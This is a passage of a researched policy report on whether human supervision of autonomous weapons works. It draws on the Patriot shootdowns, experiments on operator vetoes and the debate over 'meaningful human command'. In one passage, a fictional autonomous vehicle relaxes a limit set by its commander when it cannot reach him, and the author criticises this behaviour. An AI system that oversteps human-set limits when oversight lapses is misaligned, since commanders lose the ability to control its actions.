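Stop Killer Robots has a similar position. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

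### What five governments ask for

**Russia** agrees that human control matters but doesn't want an international rule defining it. Its delegate told the September meeting that control is important for complying with the law of war, and that states should decide its "specific forms and methods" themselves. He saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or bans. A Russian commander could therefore let a supervisor approve attacks, veto them or only watch them on a screen, and Russia could call any of these human control.

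**The United Kingdom** asks for more, but its standard is flexible. Its 2022 policy on AI in defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and accepted that this could mean supervision in real time or limits that people set beforehand. At the 2026 talks, Britain warmly welcomed the experts' report and wanted a text that was legally and operationally sound. None of this sets a minimum time for a supervisor to intervene, and nobody has to watch a weapon if its limits were set beforehand.

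**China** told the September meeting that it supports developing rules within the CCW and wanted a mandate everyone could accept. It is more open to new rules than Russia. But if the rules banned only weapons that met China's 2022 description, they would require only that someone be able to end the attack, with no standard for how well he could do it.

**Israel** has focused on which weapons the text covers. In one exchange recorded by the United Nations, its delegate welcomed the addition of "with lethal force" to the definition and acknowledged that another change addressed several of Israel's earlier concerns about ambiguous and possibly overbroad wording. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) lists Israel with the United States and Russia among the states that opposed binding commitments in November. On the Gaza border, Israeli operators reportedly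 decided on each shot, a stricter practice than anything Israel has accepted in these talks.

**Ukraine** was among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, according to LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site relaying the Guardian. That doesn't show what Ukraine would want the protocol to require of a supervisor. Ukraine's "Level 4" goal for its own robots is more informative because it leaves the final decision to fire with a person, though it is a development goal and not a promise to other countries.

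### One robot inside a fence

To illustrate these differences, suppose an army puts an armed robot inside the fence around an ammunition depot during a war. The army has marked the fence, and the robot works only at night and can't leave the enclosure. When its software detects a person inside, it warns them over a loudspeaker, waits ten seconds and fires. A supervisor watches the camera picture and can stop the robot at any point. Assume the link between the supervisor and the robot works.

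| Position | What it asks of the supervisor | May the army use the robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert group's 2026 report | Judgment and control sufficient to comply with the law of war | Perhaps, if the army can anticipate and limit the effects; the report isn't binding |
| ICRC | No amount of supervision is enough, because the targets are people | No |
| Stop Killer Robots | The same | No |
| United Kingdom | Involvement suited to the context, in real time or through limits set beforehand | Possibly |
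| China (2022 paper) | The ability to end the attack | Not "unacceptable", because the supervisor can stop it |
| Russia | Human control in a form that each state chooses | Yes, if the army complies with existing law |
| Israel | No specific demand in its remarks on the definition | Unclear; it opposed binding limits |
| Ukraine | A final human decision to fire, if it applies its "Level 4" goal | Not under that goal; its treaty position is unclear |
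| Türkiye | No constant direct control; a person may authorise the limits beforehand | Probably, if the army complies with existing law |

The answers for Britain, Türkiye and the expert group are inferences, since none has ruled on this robot. Under the US directive, the robot would need approval from senior officials or a waiver.

The fence helps with some of the legal problems because it limits where the robot can shoot and makes it less likely that a passer-by will wander in. A supervisor can also learn what is normal in a small enclosure. But an intruder isn't necessarily a combatant. The person might be a deserter, a thief or a teenager on a dare, and ten seconds isn't long for someone who doesn't understand the warning. Under the expert group's approach, the army would have to show that it had dealt with these cases. Russia accepts the same underlying law, but would let the army decide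 what the supervisor has to do about them.

If the army changed the robot's targets from people to vehicles, the ICRC would let it attack a tank that broke through the gate, but not an ordinary truck, even one full of soldiers, because a truck isn't military by nature. The US exemptions for defensive weapons don't make this distinction.

The army could instead keep people as the targets and make the robot wait for approval. A person would then select each target, which would meet the ICRC's main objection. But the ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons designed or used to be triggered by the people they target. If the robot could still be set to fire without approval, the ban would probably prohibit it even if the army never used that setting.

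## Can a supervisor stop a wrong attack in time?

A stop button is useful only if the operator can press it before the gun has finished firing. Robert Testa, the Army gun engineer mentioned in the first section, told Mobility Engineering that his branch's guns fire 10 rounds a second. His team was aiming for a delay (latency) of at most 250 milliseconds between the camera capturing a picture and the operator seeing it.

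The other two numbers are assumptions. Suppose the operator needs one second to notice that the attack is wrong and press the button, and the stop command takes 0.1 seconds to reach the gun. The total delay is

$$0.25 + 1 + 0.1 = 1.35 \text{ seconds}$$

and in that time the gun fires about 13 rounds. Most of the delay is the operator's own second, so the result depends heavily on how quick he is.

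| Time to notice and press the button (assumed) | Total delay | Rounds fired |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.85 seconds | About 8 |
| 1 second | 1.35 seconds | About 13 |
| 3 seconds | 3.35 seconds | About 33 |
| 10 seconds | 10.35 seconds | About 103 |

A link with no delay would save only three or four rounds. One second is also generous. An operator might manage it if they are already watching the right screen and see at once that something is wrong, but a wrong attack often looks like a right one. The operator has to realise that the long object in the box is a crutch. In the real military cases described below, crews had between one and five minutes and still got it wrong.

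Machine guns usually fire in bursts. A burst of five rounds lasts half a second, so it ends before even the fastest operator in the table could stop it. The operator therefore can't protect the first person targeted, but can use the stop button to prevent a second burst if the robot has to pause after each one.

A veto is therefore much more useful before the first round than after it. The robot on the road in the first section fires five seconds after it draws a box around a man. The picture reaches the operator 0.25 seconds late and his command takes 0.1 seconds to reach the robot, so he has 4.65 seconds to look and decide. That's long enough to see the man raise his hands, but not to ask another unit who he is.

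Latency also makes it harder for a person to aim. Someone running at 5 metres per second covers 1.25 metres in 250 milliseconds, so the operator may be shooting at a place the runner has already left. Testa said people begin to notice a delay at about 250 milliseconds, so an operator might not realise the picture is old. He said crews of large military drones cope with much longer satellite delays because they launch one missile that guides itself to the target. His branch was shooting unguided bullets in cluttered surroundings, and he didn't think it had much "wiggle room".

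### How many robots can one person watch?

The operator has his 4.65 seconds only if he is looking at that robot. Robotics researchers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many robots one person can run at once. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* starts from a robot's neglect time, which is how long it can keep working well without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to deal with it.

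With a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 15, a robot takes up 15 of every 75 seconds, or a fifth of the operator's attention. He can therefore run five of them:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1 = \frac{60}{15} + 1 = 5$$

A robot that maps a building stands idle for a while if it is neglected too long, but an armed robot that may fire at any moment unless vetoed may shoot someone while the operator is looking elsewhere. The armed robot's safe neglect time is therefore close to zero, however well it drives itself, and the estimate falls to $0/15 + 1 = 1$.

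If the same robot needs approval before firing, it holds its fire while the operator is busy, so its neglect time can stay at 60 seconds and the estimate at five robots. **By this estimate, one person can safely supervise fewer robots with a veto than with approval before firing**, even though armies are interested in the veto partly because it could let one person run many robots. An army could avoid this problem by locking every gun except the one on the robot the operator is watching, but the operator would then be supervising only one weapon at a time.

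The formula has serious limits. It uses averages, and an operator who runs exactly five of these robots is always busy and has no spare time if two of them need him at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that estimates for drones have to include the time vehicles spend waiting for a person, because the waits could lead to a system failure. Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, list three kinds of wait. A vehicle waits while the operator understands and solves its problem, while he deals with other vehicles, and while he has not yet noticed a change. If the last two add 15 seconds to each 15-second interaction, the estimate drops from five robots to three.

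Waiting is especially dangerous under a veto. Suppose an operator has two robots, each needing his attention for 15 seconds out of every 75, and one signals that it will fire in five seconds. There is a 20% chance that he is busy with the other. If he is, and he finishes that task first, there is a two-thirds chance that it will take him more than five seconds. So about 13% of the time, the five seconds would run out before he looked at the warning, even though by the formula he could handle five robots.

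For ordinary work, the fan-out formula can underestimate how many robots one operator can manage. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* finds mathematically that the largest manageable team is always at least as large as the formula's estimate. Its size also depends on how much the two times in the formula vary and on the order in which the operator serves the robots. But that analysis is about getting more work out of a team, where a robot that waits loses only time. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) propose a model that they say is more accurate than the usual ones based on neglect time.

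In practice, the ratio of operators to robots varies with the task, from two or three people for one robot to one person for 12 or 16 robots. Interaction time explains much of the difference. In one study of remote driving, an intervention took 161 seconds on average. With a minute of neglect time, that gives a fan-out of about 1.4, so one person could manage one vehicle but not two. Performance can also fall well before the operator reaches the limit. In US Army simulations, people spotted significantly fewer targets with eight robots than with four.

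### Overriding a robot in a model city

Fan-out is about whether the operator looks in time, but he must also then make the right decision. Researchers at the University of Central Florida tested operators' decisions for the US Army, using robots that had to follow rules of engagement. *An Overview of Humans and Autonomy for Military Environments* (Barnes, Chen and colleagues, 2013) describes two of their experiments, neither of which involved shooting.

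The first used small robotic vehicles in a model of an Iraqi city, both at 1/35 scale. Each time something significant appeared, somebody or something had to do three jobs: detect it and stop the robot, identify it, and choose an action that the rules of engagement allowed. The researchers wrote the rules themselves and gave them to the participants before each session. They compared three arrangements:

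- **Manual:** the operator did all three jobs.
- **Autonomous:** software did all three, but the operator could override its identification and its choice of action.
- **Collaborative:** software detected the object and chose the action, and the operator identified the object.

Operators working manually detected the object and stopped the robot only 37% of the time, compared with 67% in the autonomous arrangement and 58% in the collaborative one. Driving a robot by hand evidently leaves little attention for surprises, so the software was a big improvement even though it missed a third of them.

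The collaborative arrangement worked best for identification and choice of action combined, except when the operator's workload was high. People were good at recognising what the software had found, but choosing the action under the rules "was best left to automation". Barnes and colleagues concluded that an operator who overrides the software can make things worse.

This doesn't mean that software is better than people at applying rules of engagement in general. The experiment's rules presumably had a right answer for each type of object, so once someone had identified the object, applying the rules may have been close to looking up the answer. Real rules about hostile intent or surrender can't be applied that way. The experiment supports having the machine detect objects and the person identify them, which is roughly what happens when a robot stops, shows the operator a picture and waits.

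The second experiment compared approval and veto directly in a computer simulation. Pedestrians crossed a robot's path, and the software chose a response under the rules. Sometimes the right response was to keep driving, for example because intelligence suggested that stopping there was dangerous. In one condition, the software acted alone. In the second, it stopped the robot, suggested a response and waited for the participant to approve or change it. In the third, it carried out its choice unless the participant overrode it. The researchers also set the software to choose correctly either 60% or 90% of the time.

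Participants with a veto did best overall. When the software was unreliable, they corrected many of its mistakes, and when it was reliable, they mostly left it alone and did almost as well as the software by itself. Participants who had to approve each response wrongly second-guessed reliable software more often. They trusted their arrangement more than full autonomy but performed worse.

These results are evidence in favour of a veto, and they contradict the common assumption that more human involvement always means fewer mistakes. But the comparison seems to have counted all mistakes alike, which is a poor way to judge a weapon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot proposes 100 attacks and 10 of them are wrong. An operator who must approve each attack lets through 2 of the wrong ones and blocks 15 justified ones, making 17 mistakes. An operator with a veto lets through 5 wrong attacks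 and blocks 2 justified ones, making 7 mistakes. The veto leads to 10 fewer mistakes, but the robot attacks the wrong people five times instead of twice.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented cases from combat involve Patriot, the US Army's system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. It has a semi-automatic mode, in which the operator must approve before it fires, and an automatic mode, in which the operator can only veto. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

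The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared on their radar indicating an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

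The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that the crew had followed their rules of engagement and that the US investigation found no negligence. The British inquiry found eight contributory factors, most of which predated that minute. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from around the world instead of the known Iraqi threat, so a descending Tornado could meet them. The rules of engagement didn't protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified. The Tornado's reply equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about, and the battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second, simpler reply system.

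The battery was also working "autonomously", the Ministry of Defence's term for being largely cut off from other units. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had to radio its headquarters through a neighbouring battery. According to the inquiry, a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the aircraft as friendly.

The army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training concentrated on recognising typical threats, not on spotting false alarms. The crew could have prevented this attack by waiting, because the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

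After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, explains how they arranged this and how it went wrong. The batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screens. The officer in charge at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers to be made ready. He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

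The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. Two batteries and the command post all reported a missile, and each report made the other crews more confident. They shouldn't have treated these reports as independent confirmation if the same interference was affecting both radars. Central Command found that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles, but in Hawley's account the officer ordered only that the launchers be ready. The two accounts agree if the investigators counted the order to ready the launchers, which caused the launch, as an order to launch.

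An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because he hadn't ended the engagement after the missile launched, which Patriot operators can do. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported, without giving details, that investigators also found violations of standard launch procedures. Central Command decided not to discipline anyone.

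The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot's engagements in the war, which matches Hawley's count of two in eleven. *Machine Failing* (2024), a scholarly study of software in military accidents, gives three in twelve. It includes an incident in which a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16 and the pilot fired a missile at the battery, injuring no one.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reported that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. It judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles caused damage. But the board criticised Patriot's largely automatic procedures because they suited a heavy missile attack, whereas in Iraq there were about 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. With 41,000 flights, mistaking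 even one in 10,000 for a missile would put about four friendly aircraft in danger. The board wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

*Machine Failing* places much of the blame on how the Pentagon bought the software. Patriot's problem with telling friend from foe had already come up in training exercises. But under the contractor Raytheon's development method, operators gave serious feedback only when the system was nearly finished.

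The study finds a similar pattern in the USS Vincennes' attack on the Iranian airliner, which killed 290 people. In the 1970s, an engineer on the ship's Aegis system had argued for a display that showed how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, but he lost. Operators had to compare altitudes from different moments and work out the rate themselves during combat. The computer may also have given the airliner's track number to another aircraft without alerting the crew. The crew had about four minutes between the airliner appearing on radar and the decision to fire, which might have been enough with a better display.

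### Boredom and trust

In 2004 the general who commanded the Army's air defence centre asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that they mostly can't, because people are very poor at watching a machine for long periods when nothing unusual happens. When something goes wrong, they are slow to notice and then need more time to work out what is happening. Their skills also decline because the machine normally does the work.

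Long periods without a mistake cause a second problem, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Patriot crews did this partly because the Army taught them to. Hawley says the official requirement for "positive human control" often meant little more than having someone present at the control station. He regards a supervised system as fully automated in practice if its crew is inadequately trained. Human Rights Watch similarly counts a weapon with ineffective supervision as fully autonomous, though Hawley doesn't oppose highly automated weapons.

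A more recent case suggests that people can be slow to stop an attack even after someone tells them it is wrong. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both aviators ejected safely (Fabey, *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*). Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the ship had mistaken friendly aircraft for an anti-ship missile. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Investigators found that the officer responsible for the battle watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, though a quicker order might not have saved the jet. Ships in the area had faced dozens of real missiles in the preceding months, and it is hard for people to change their minds about a threat they have been expecting.

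Perry World House's recent policy paper *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main danger of military AI comes from how people use and over-rely on it, since even very autonomous systems mostly work in teams with humans. *Hands on the Trigger*, a 2026 policy paper from ARI, argues that autonomy is most useful when decisions must be fast or communications fail, which is also when automation bias is strongest and no human can step in. The claim that no human can step in is almost true by definition when communications fail, because an operator can't stop a robot he can't reach. The claim about automation bias fits the Patriot cases, but the model-city experiments complicate it, because participants who had to approve each response typically trusted reliable software too little.

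Taking work away from the operator has mixed effects. The Gaming Research Integration for Learning Lab had people work with four software teammates to photograph soldiers and mark them as friendly, enemy or not a target. With more automation, participants felt less stress, had less to do and performed better, but the researchers warn that automation can make operators complacent. A short experiment may understate this risk, because complacency tends to grow over weeks in which the machine is right.

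### What makes supervision work better

Supervisors do better when the machine shows them where to look. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) warn that a person who supervises several tasks may neglect the urgent one, with possibly catastrophic results. They propose computing where the operator's attention should go and guiding him there. For armed robots, the screen of the robot closest to firing could come to the front automatically. This would reduce the risk in the two-robot example, but not if both robots were about to fire at once.

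Such alerts will sometimes be wrong, and designers have to choose whether to accept more false alarms or more missed problems. In an Army simulation that Barnes and colleagues describe, a software assistant called RoboLeader helped people manage several robots while they also looked for targets. Participants scanned for targets better when the assistant raised too many alarms than when it missed real problems. They could check a false alarm with a glance at the map, but participants whose assistant missed problems had to keep watching the map themselves. So for a warning such as "this person may be surrendering", designers should probably accept more false alarms, as long as they are easy to check and don't come so often that operators start to ignore them.

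In another simulation, the operator and RoboLeader had to trap a moving vehicle with four robots. When the software planned everything, it found the correct solution 86% of the time. When the operator chose the robots' final positions and the software planned the rest, they found it 96% of the time. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it was in the same direction as the collaborative result in the model city. Hardin and Goodrich, in *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, also found that overall performance was better when a supervisor and a group of searchers decided together how much autonomy to use than when the searchers decided alone.

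Training also helps, but it takes more time than armies like to spend. Hawley wants operators to practise on difficult and ambiguous cases, instead of repeating standard drills, until they know when to trust the system. After 2003 the Army began to teach Patriot crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications. But the Army didn't lengthen the training much, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script.

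### From radar screens to people on foot

The findings about attention should apply to ground robots almost unchanged, because they are about how people behave when supervising a weapon. An operator who has watched an empty road for six hours is in the same position as a Patriot crew on a quiet night. He could also make the same mistake as the officer who ordered the launchers to ready. If a robot is in a mode where unlocking the gun lets it fire by itself, an operator who unlocks it as a precaution unknowingly orders an attack.

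False confirmation could be just as dangerous on the ground. If a drone and a robot use the same recognition software, both may mistake a shovel for a rifle, and the two matching reports will make the operator more confident than he should be. The ratio of friendly to enemy objects is also likely to be a problem in any inhabited area, where nearly everyone the robot sees is a civilian.

Identification is harder on the ground than in the air. The inquiries into the Patriot cases could recommend repairs to the friend-or-foe equipment and safe corridors for returning aircraft, but a farmer carries no such equipment and doesn't know which paths the army considers safe. A robot's operator also can't stop a bullet once it has been fired, whereas a Patriot crew can sometimes abort a missile in flight.

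The most important difference, though, is that the operator of a ground robot usually has more time. The crew that shot down the Tornado thought a missile was about to hit them. A ground robot's operator is normally out of danger and can wait, unless the robot is protecting soldiers under fire or, like Phalanx, shooting at something that will arrive within seconds.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, required batteries to get permission from an Air Force controller for every shot, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a controller can give permission. The Israeli procedure on the Gaza border suggests that the same rule would be far more practical for a gun used against people on foot.

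## Does setting the rules in advance count as human control?

If a gun can fire a dozen rounds before its operator can stop it, people have to make most of their contribution earlier, when they decide where to send the robot and what it may shoot at. Many military writers regard those decisions as human control, and they are the only kind of control available when a robot has lost its radio link. Critics answer that people must also control the particular attack.

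Both sides argue over "meaningful human control", a standard without an agreed definition. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws four common elements from earlier studies of the term. Operators need training and clear information about the weapon. They also need a way to intervene and enough time to understand what they are looking at. Designers must test the weapon until it behaves predictably, and a system of accountability must cover it from design to disposal. An army that sets the rules in advance and then loses contact can still provide the training, testing and accountability, but not the chance to intervene. The dispute is therefore largely about whether a weapon can be under meaningful human control without that chance.

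### Judgment before activation

Deveraux argues that people always control an autonomous weapon because they design it, give it a mission, and decide when and where to use it. He quotes Joseph Chapa, a former AI ethics officer for the US Air Force, who says that whether a human is in the loop "depends upon where we draw the loop". Deveraux would draw it around the whole process. He also borrows a test from Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. Under Work's test, an army meets the US standard of human judgment if a person deliberately decides on a lawful attack and the weapon's use follows directly from that decision.

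Commanders and their staff make many decisions before an attack. Cherry and Johnson, who taught law at the US Naval War College, describe the six phases of US targeting doctrine in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020). The commander sets the objectives, and the staff develop and check a list of targets. The staff then compare the available weapons and estimate how much harm each would do to civilians. The commander approves, changes or rejects the plan, units carry it out, and the staff assess the result. An autonomous weapon would be one of the weapons compared, and the staff could reject it for a safer one. Rules of engagement can also limit its targets, range, munitions and time in operation. Cherry and Johnson compare the weapon to a platoon of Marines that has a mission and some freedom in how to accomplish it.

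Deveraux has a good precedent from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The US Army fired artillery shells that each released two small munitions on parachutes. Each munition scanned a circle about 150 metres across and fired down at a vehicle it found there. The gunners chose where and when to fire but not which vehicles to hit, and the shells destroyed nearly 50 vehicles. It would be odd to say that nobody exercised judgment over those attacks.

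But the argument is weaker for another weapon in Deveraux's history, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a small American flying weapon that would have searched a wide area for its own targets. It did well in tests. According to Work, Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially if the search area grew or the mission got longer. A munition on a parachute searches only during its descent, so what the gunners knew when they fired is probably still true, while a robot that patrols for two days may be acting on information that is no longer true.

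Deveraux's wide loop is also too broad a definition of control. If people control a weapon simply because they built and launched it, then they control a robot that they send into a crowded market with no limits. Deveraux obviously doesn't want that, and his framework requires restrictions on where, when and against what a unit may use the weapon. Since even a reckless commander is in control by his definition, his argument has to depend on those restrictions.

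### Commanding a robot instead of controlling it

Hepworth and colleagues, most of whom work at Australian universities, propose replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". The idea comes from mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a mission and leaves subordinates to work out how to carry it out. They object to control as a standard because it needs a communications link that an enemy can jam, and because waiting for a person loses much of the speed that makes autonomy attractive. They add that militaries already assign responsibility through command.

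Devitt used the term in 2023 for instructions modelled on advance care directives, in which patients decide about their own treatment before they become too ill to be asked. The comparison helps explain how a decision can govern later events. Unlike a patient, though, a commander is deciding what happens to strangers.

The only worked example that Hepworth and colleagues give is a fictional medical evacuation. A commander assigns a driverless vehicle to take an unconscious soldier to surgery. It offers three routes, and he picks a partly covered one. He tells it to put concealment ahead of speed, and to notify him with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. Later a fallen tree blocks the track. The only suitable detour would add 7%, and the vehicle's request for guidance doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about it partway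 through and approves.

Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success, and with a dying soldier on board it probably is. In an armed robot, the same behaviour would be alarming. The vehicle was supposed to consult someone before exceeding a limit, but it relaxed the limit when it couldn't reach that person. If an armed robot's limit were "ask before attacking anyone outside the marked area", jamming its radio would remove the protection for everyone outside that area.

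The best reply is that a commander could make some limits absolute, including a rule that the gun never fires without permission. This would fit with Hepworth and colleagues' view that robots should act only within behaviour that someone has certified beforehand. But such a rule is the same as requiring approval before firing. The idea of command adds something only if the robot may sometimes decide to shoot by itself, and the evacuation provides no evidence about whether it should.

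Hepworth and colleagues accept that the mutual trust between a commander and a lieutenant in mission command doesn't extend to machines, but they think a commander's confidence in a well-tested robot can serve the same purpose. That seems right for finding a route. But a lieutenant, unlike a robot, can also tell his commander that an order is wrong, and can face a court martial for obeying it.

### Is a veto any better?

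Noel Sharkey objected during the 2019 argument over ATLAS that the power to veto a machine's choice isn't meaningful control. An operator who has only a veto may never form an opinion about the target. If a veto is too little control, humans would seem to have even less over a robot that follows its orders with nobody watching.

A planner can think harder than a supervisor, so this doesn't quite follow. Someone who has spent two days studying a road, asking who uses it and choosing the safest hours may understand the likely targets far better than an operator who has less than five seconds to look at a box on a screen. Sharkey's objection is a strong argument against relying on a veto. To show that planning isn't enough either, the critics need to identify something that planners can't know.

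*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by SIPRI and the Red Cross, points out that people who activate an autonomous weapon don't know which target it will attack, or exactly when and where. A planner can conclude that enemy fighters use a certain road, but he can't consider whether a particular man who later walks down it is one of them. If the weapon follows rules set in advance, nobody else will consider that either.

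Gunners seldom know who is in the trench they are shelling, as defenders point out, but they choose when to fire as well as where, so they have some idea of what is there when the shell lands. A robot that waits for someone to turn up is more like an anti-personnel mine. Most countries have banned those mines, which makes them an awkward precedent for Deveraux.

Conditions can also change after activation. Boulanin and colleagues give the example of a house that is a lawful target while enemy soldiers use it and stops being one when they leave. The law of war requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target isn't military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. A commander whose robot can't report to him has very little information for making that judgment.

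Cherry and Johnson accept that this duty rests with the commander and lasts throughout the mission. They also say that his approval of an autonomous weapon holds only while the expected harm stays proportionate, up to the attack itself. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that planning alone is enough. They answer that a commander may leave the proportionality check to the weapon if he is reasonably certain the weapon can do it, and that armies would use such weapons where civilians are unlikely to be at risk. That works well on an empty stretch of sea, but in a village the robot would have to make judgments for which nobody has a measurement.

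Lawyers disagree about when such an attack begins, which affects how far ahead a commander must predict its effects. Some say it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues say it begins at activation, because from then on anyone in the area who fits the target profile is in danger. On their view, a robot's week-long patrol seems to count as a week-long attack, and the commander would need to be reasonably sure of its effects for the whole week before switching it on. A rule requiring him to renew the order every few hours would be much easier to satisfy.

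Critics also object to empty assurances about a human in the loop, which Wilson and colleagues call "humanwashing". They point out that some European data protection rights apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to put a person somewhere in the process. The US directive creates a similar incentive, since a weapon whose operator selects the targets can avoid the senior review.

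They also cite a review of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. The studies did not involve people firing weapons, so the result may not apply here. If it does, it undermines both the comforting label and the critics' own remedy of having a person check each attack.

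### Can one kind of control make up for another?

Boulanin and colleagues avoid a choice between planning and supervision. They sort the practical measures into three kinds:

- **Limits on the weapon:** what types of target it may attack, for which task, where and for how long, with a way to deactivate it and safeguards if it fails.
- **Limits on the surroundings:** using it only where there are no civilians, or keeping them out while it operates.
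- **Human–machine interaction:** letting people supervise the weapon and step in when necessary.

They conclude that armies need to combine all three, but don't say how much of each. There seems to be some room for trade-offs, because Phalanx's narrow range of targets and open surroundings make up for a veto that its crew can rarely use in time.

On land, an army might replace the supervisor with a fence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 civilians a month walk through an area that a robot guards. Its software wrongly selects 5% of them, and a supervisor fails to stop 40% of those attacks, so the robot attacks $100 \times 0.05 \times 0.4 = 2$ civilians a month. With a fence that lets in only 10 civilians a month and no supervisor, the figure drops to $10 \times 0.05 \times 1 = 0.5$, so in this example the fence protects more people than the supervisor did.

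The calculation is weak because it assumes that the controls fail separately, when in a war they can fail together. An artillery barrage might break the fence, cut the radio link and send 100 villagers running through the gap. The robot would then attack $100 \times 0.05 \times 1 = 5$ of them in one night, even though every control had looked adequate the day before.

So strength in one kind of control can make up for weakness in another, but only while the conditions the army planned for hold. Somebody, or at least a sensor, has to notice when they no longer do. An army that relies on a fence should therefore make the gun lock itself when the fence breaks or the link drops. Commanders may resist this because they would lose some protection when an enemy attack is most likely.

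### What happened when people pulled the trigger

The best evidence for earlier control comes from CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations. It warned delegates in Geneva against assuming that having a person make the final decision to fire would prevent civilian deaths. In Afghanistan, about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused came from people deciding to attack civilians they had mistaken for fighters.

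In February 2010, the crew of a Predator drone watched a small group of vehicles in Uruzgan province for about three and a half hours. Analysts studying the video reported children. There were many people in the loop, but the drone crew never passed this report on to the troops on the ground, who had to decide whether to attack. Helicopters fired on the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties.

From 2009 the international force in Afghanistan did more of the work in advance. Planners studied what normal life looked like in an area, so that soldiers would be less likely to mistake it for enemy activity. They also placed snipers in key positions beforehand, which reduced the need for artillery and bombs. Civilian casualties fell over time, with no apparent harm to the missions or to the force's own troops.

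CNA also reports that for a period in Afghanistan, drones had civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft. The drones had excellent cameras and precise weapons, but their chain of command was complicated and information sharing was poor. This fits CNA's argument that the process around a weapon can matter more than the weapon or who fires it.

Critics answer, with good reason, that people still made the final decision in the improved operations. The Afghan evidence shows that better planning helps a soldier who then decides whether to shoot, but not what would have happened if no soldier had made that decision. The force also changed its guidance, training and tactics together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

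A study of incidents is also biased, because it counts the attacks that went wrong and misses most of those that somebody called off. Even in Uruzgan, the helicopter pilots stopped firing and reported possible civilian casualties when they saw people running from the vehicles in brightly coloured clothes, which Afghan women often wore. They stopped too late for many of the victims, but a robot with orders to destroy the vehicles and everyone in them would have kept firing unless a planner had included a rule about clothes.

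The Red Cross told CNA that people would probably still need control over the final step, either by pulling the trigger or by being able to call off the attack. CNA agrees that human judgment remains essential, but not that a person has to pull the trigger. Its evidence shows that having a person pull the trigger isn't enough, but can't establish whether it is necessary.

### A death on a ridge

A robot can follow its rules and still kill the wrong person. CNA illustrates this with early self-driving cars. One study found that they were five times as likely as ordinary cars to be in a crash, although they were never at fault. They followed the rules of the road but didn't anticipate other people's bad driving.

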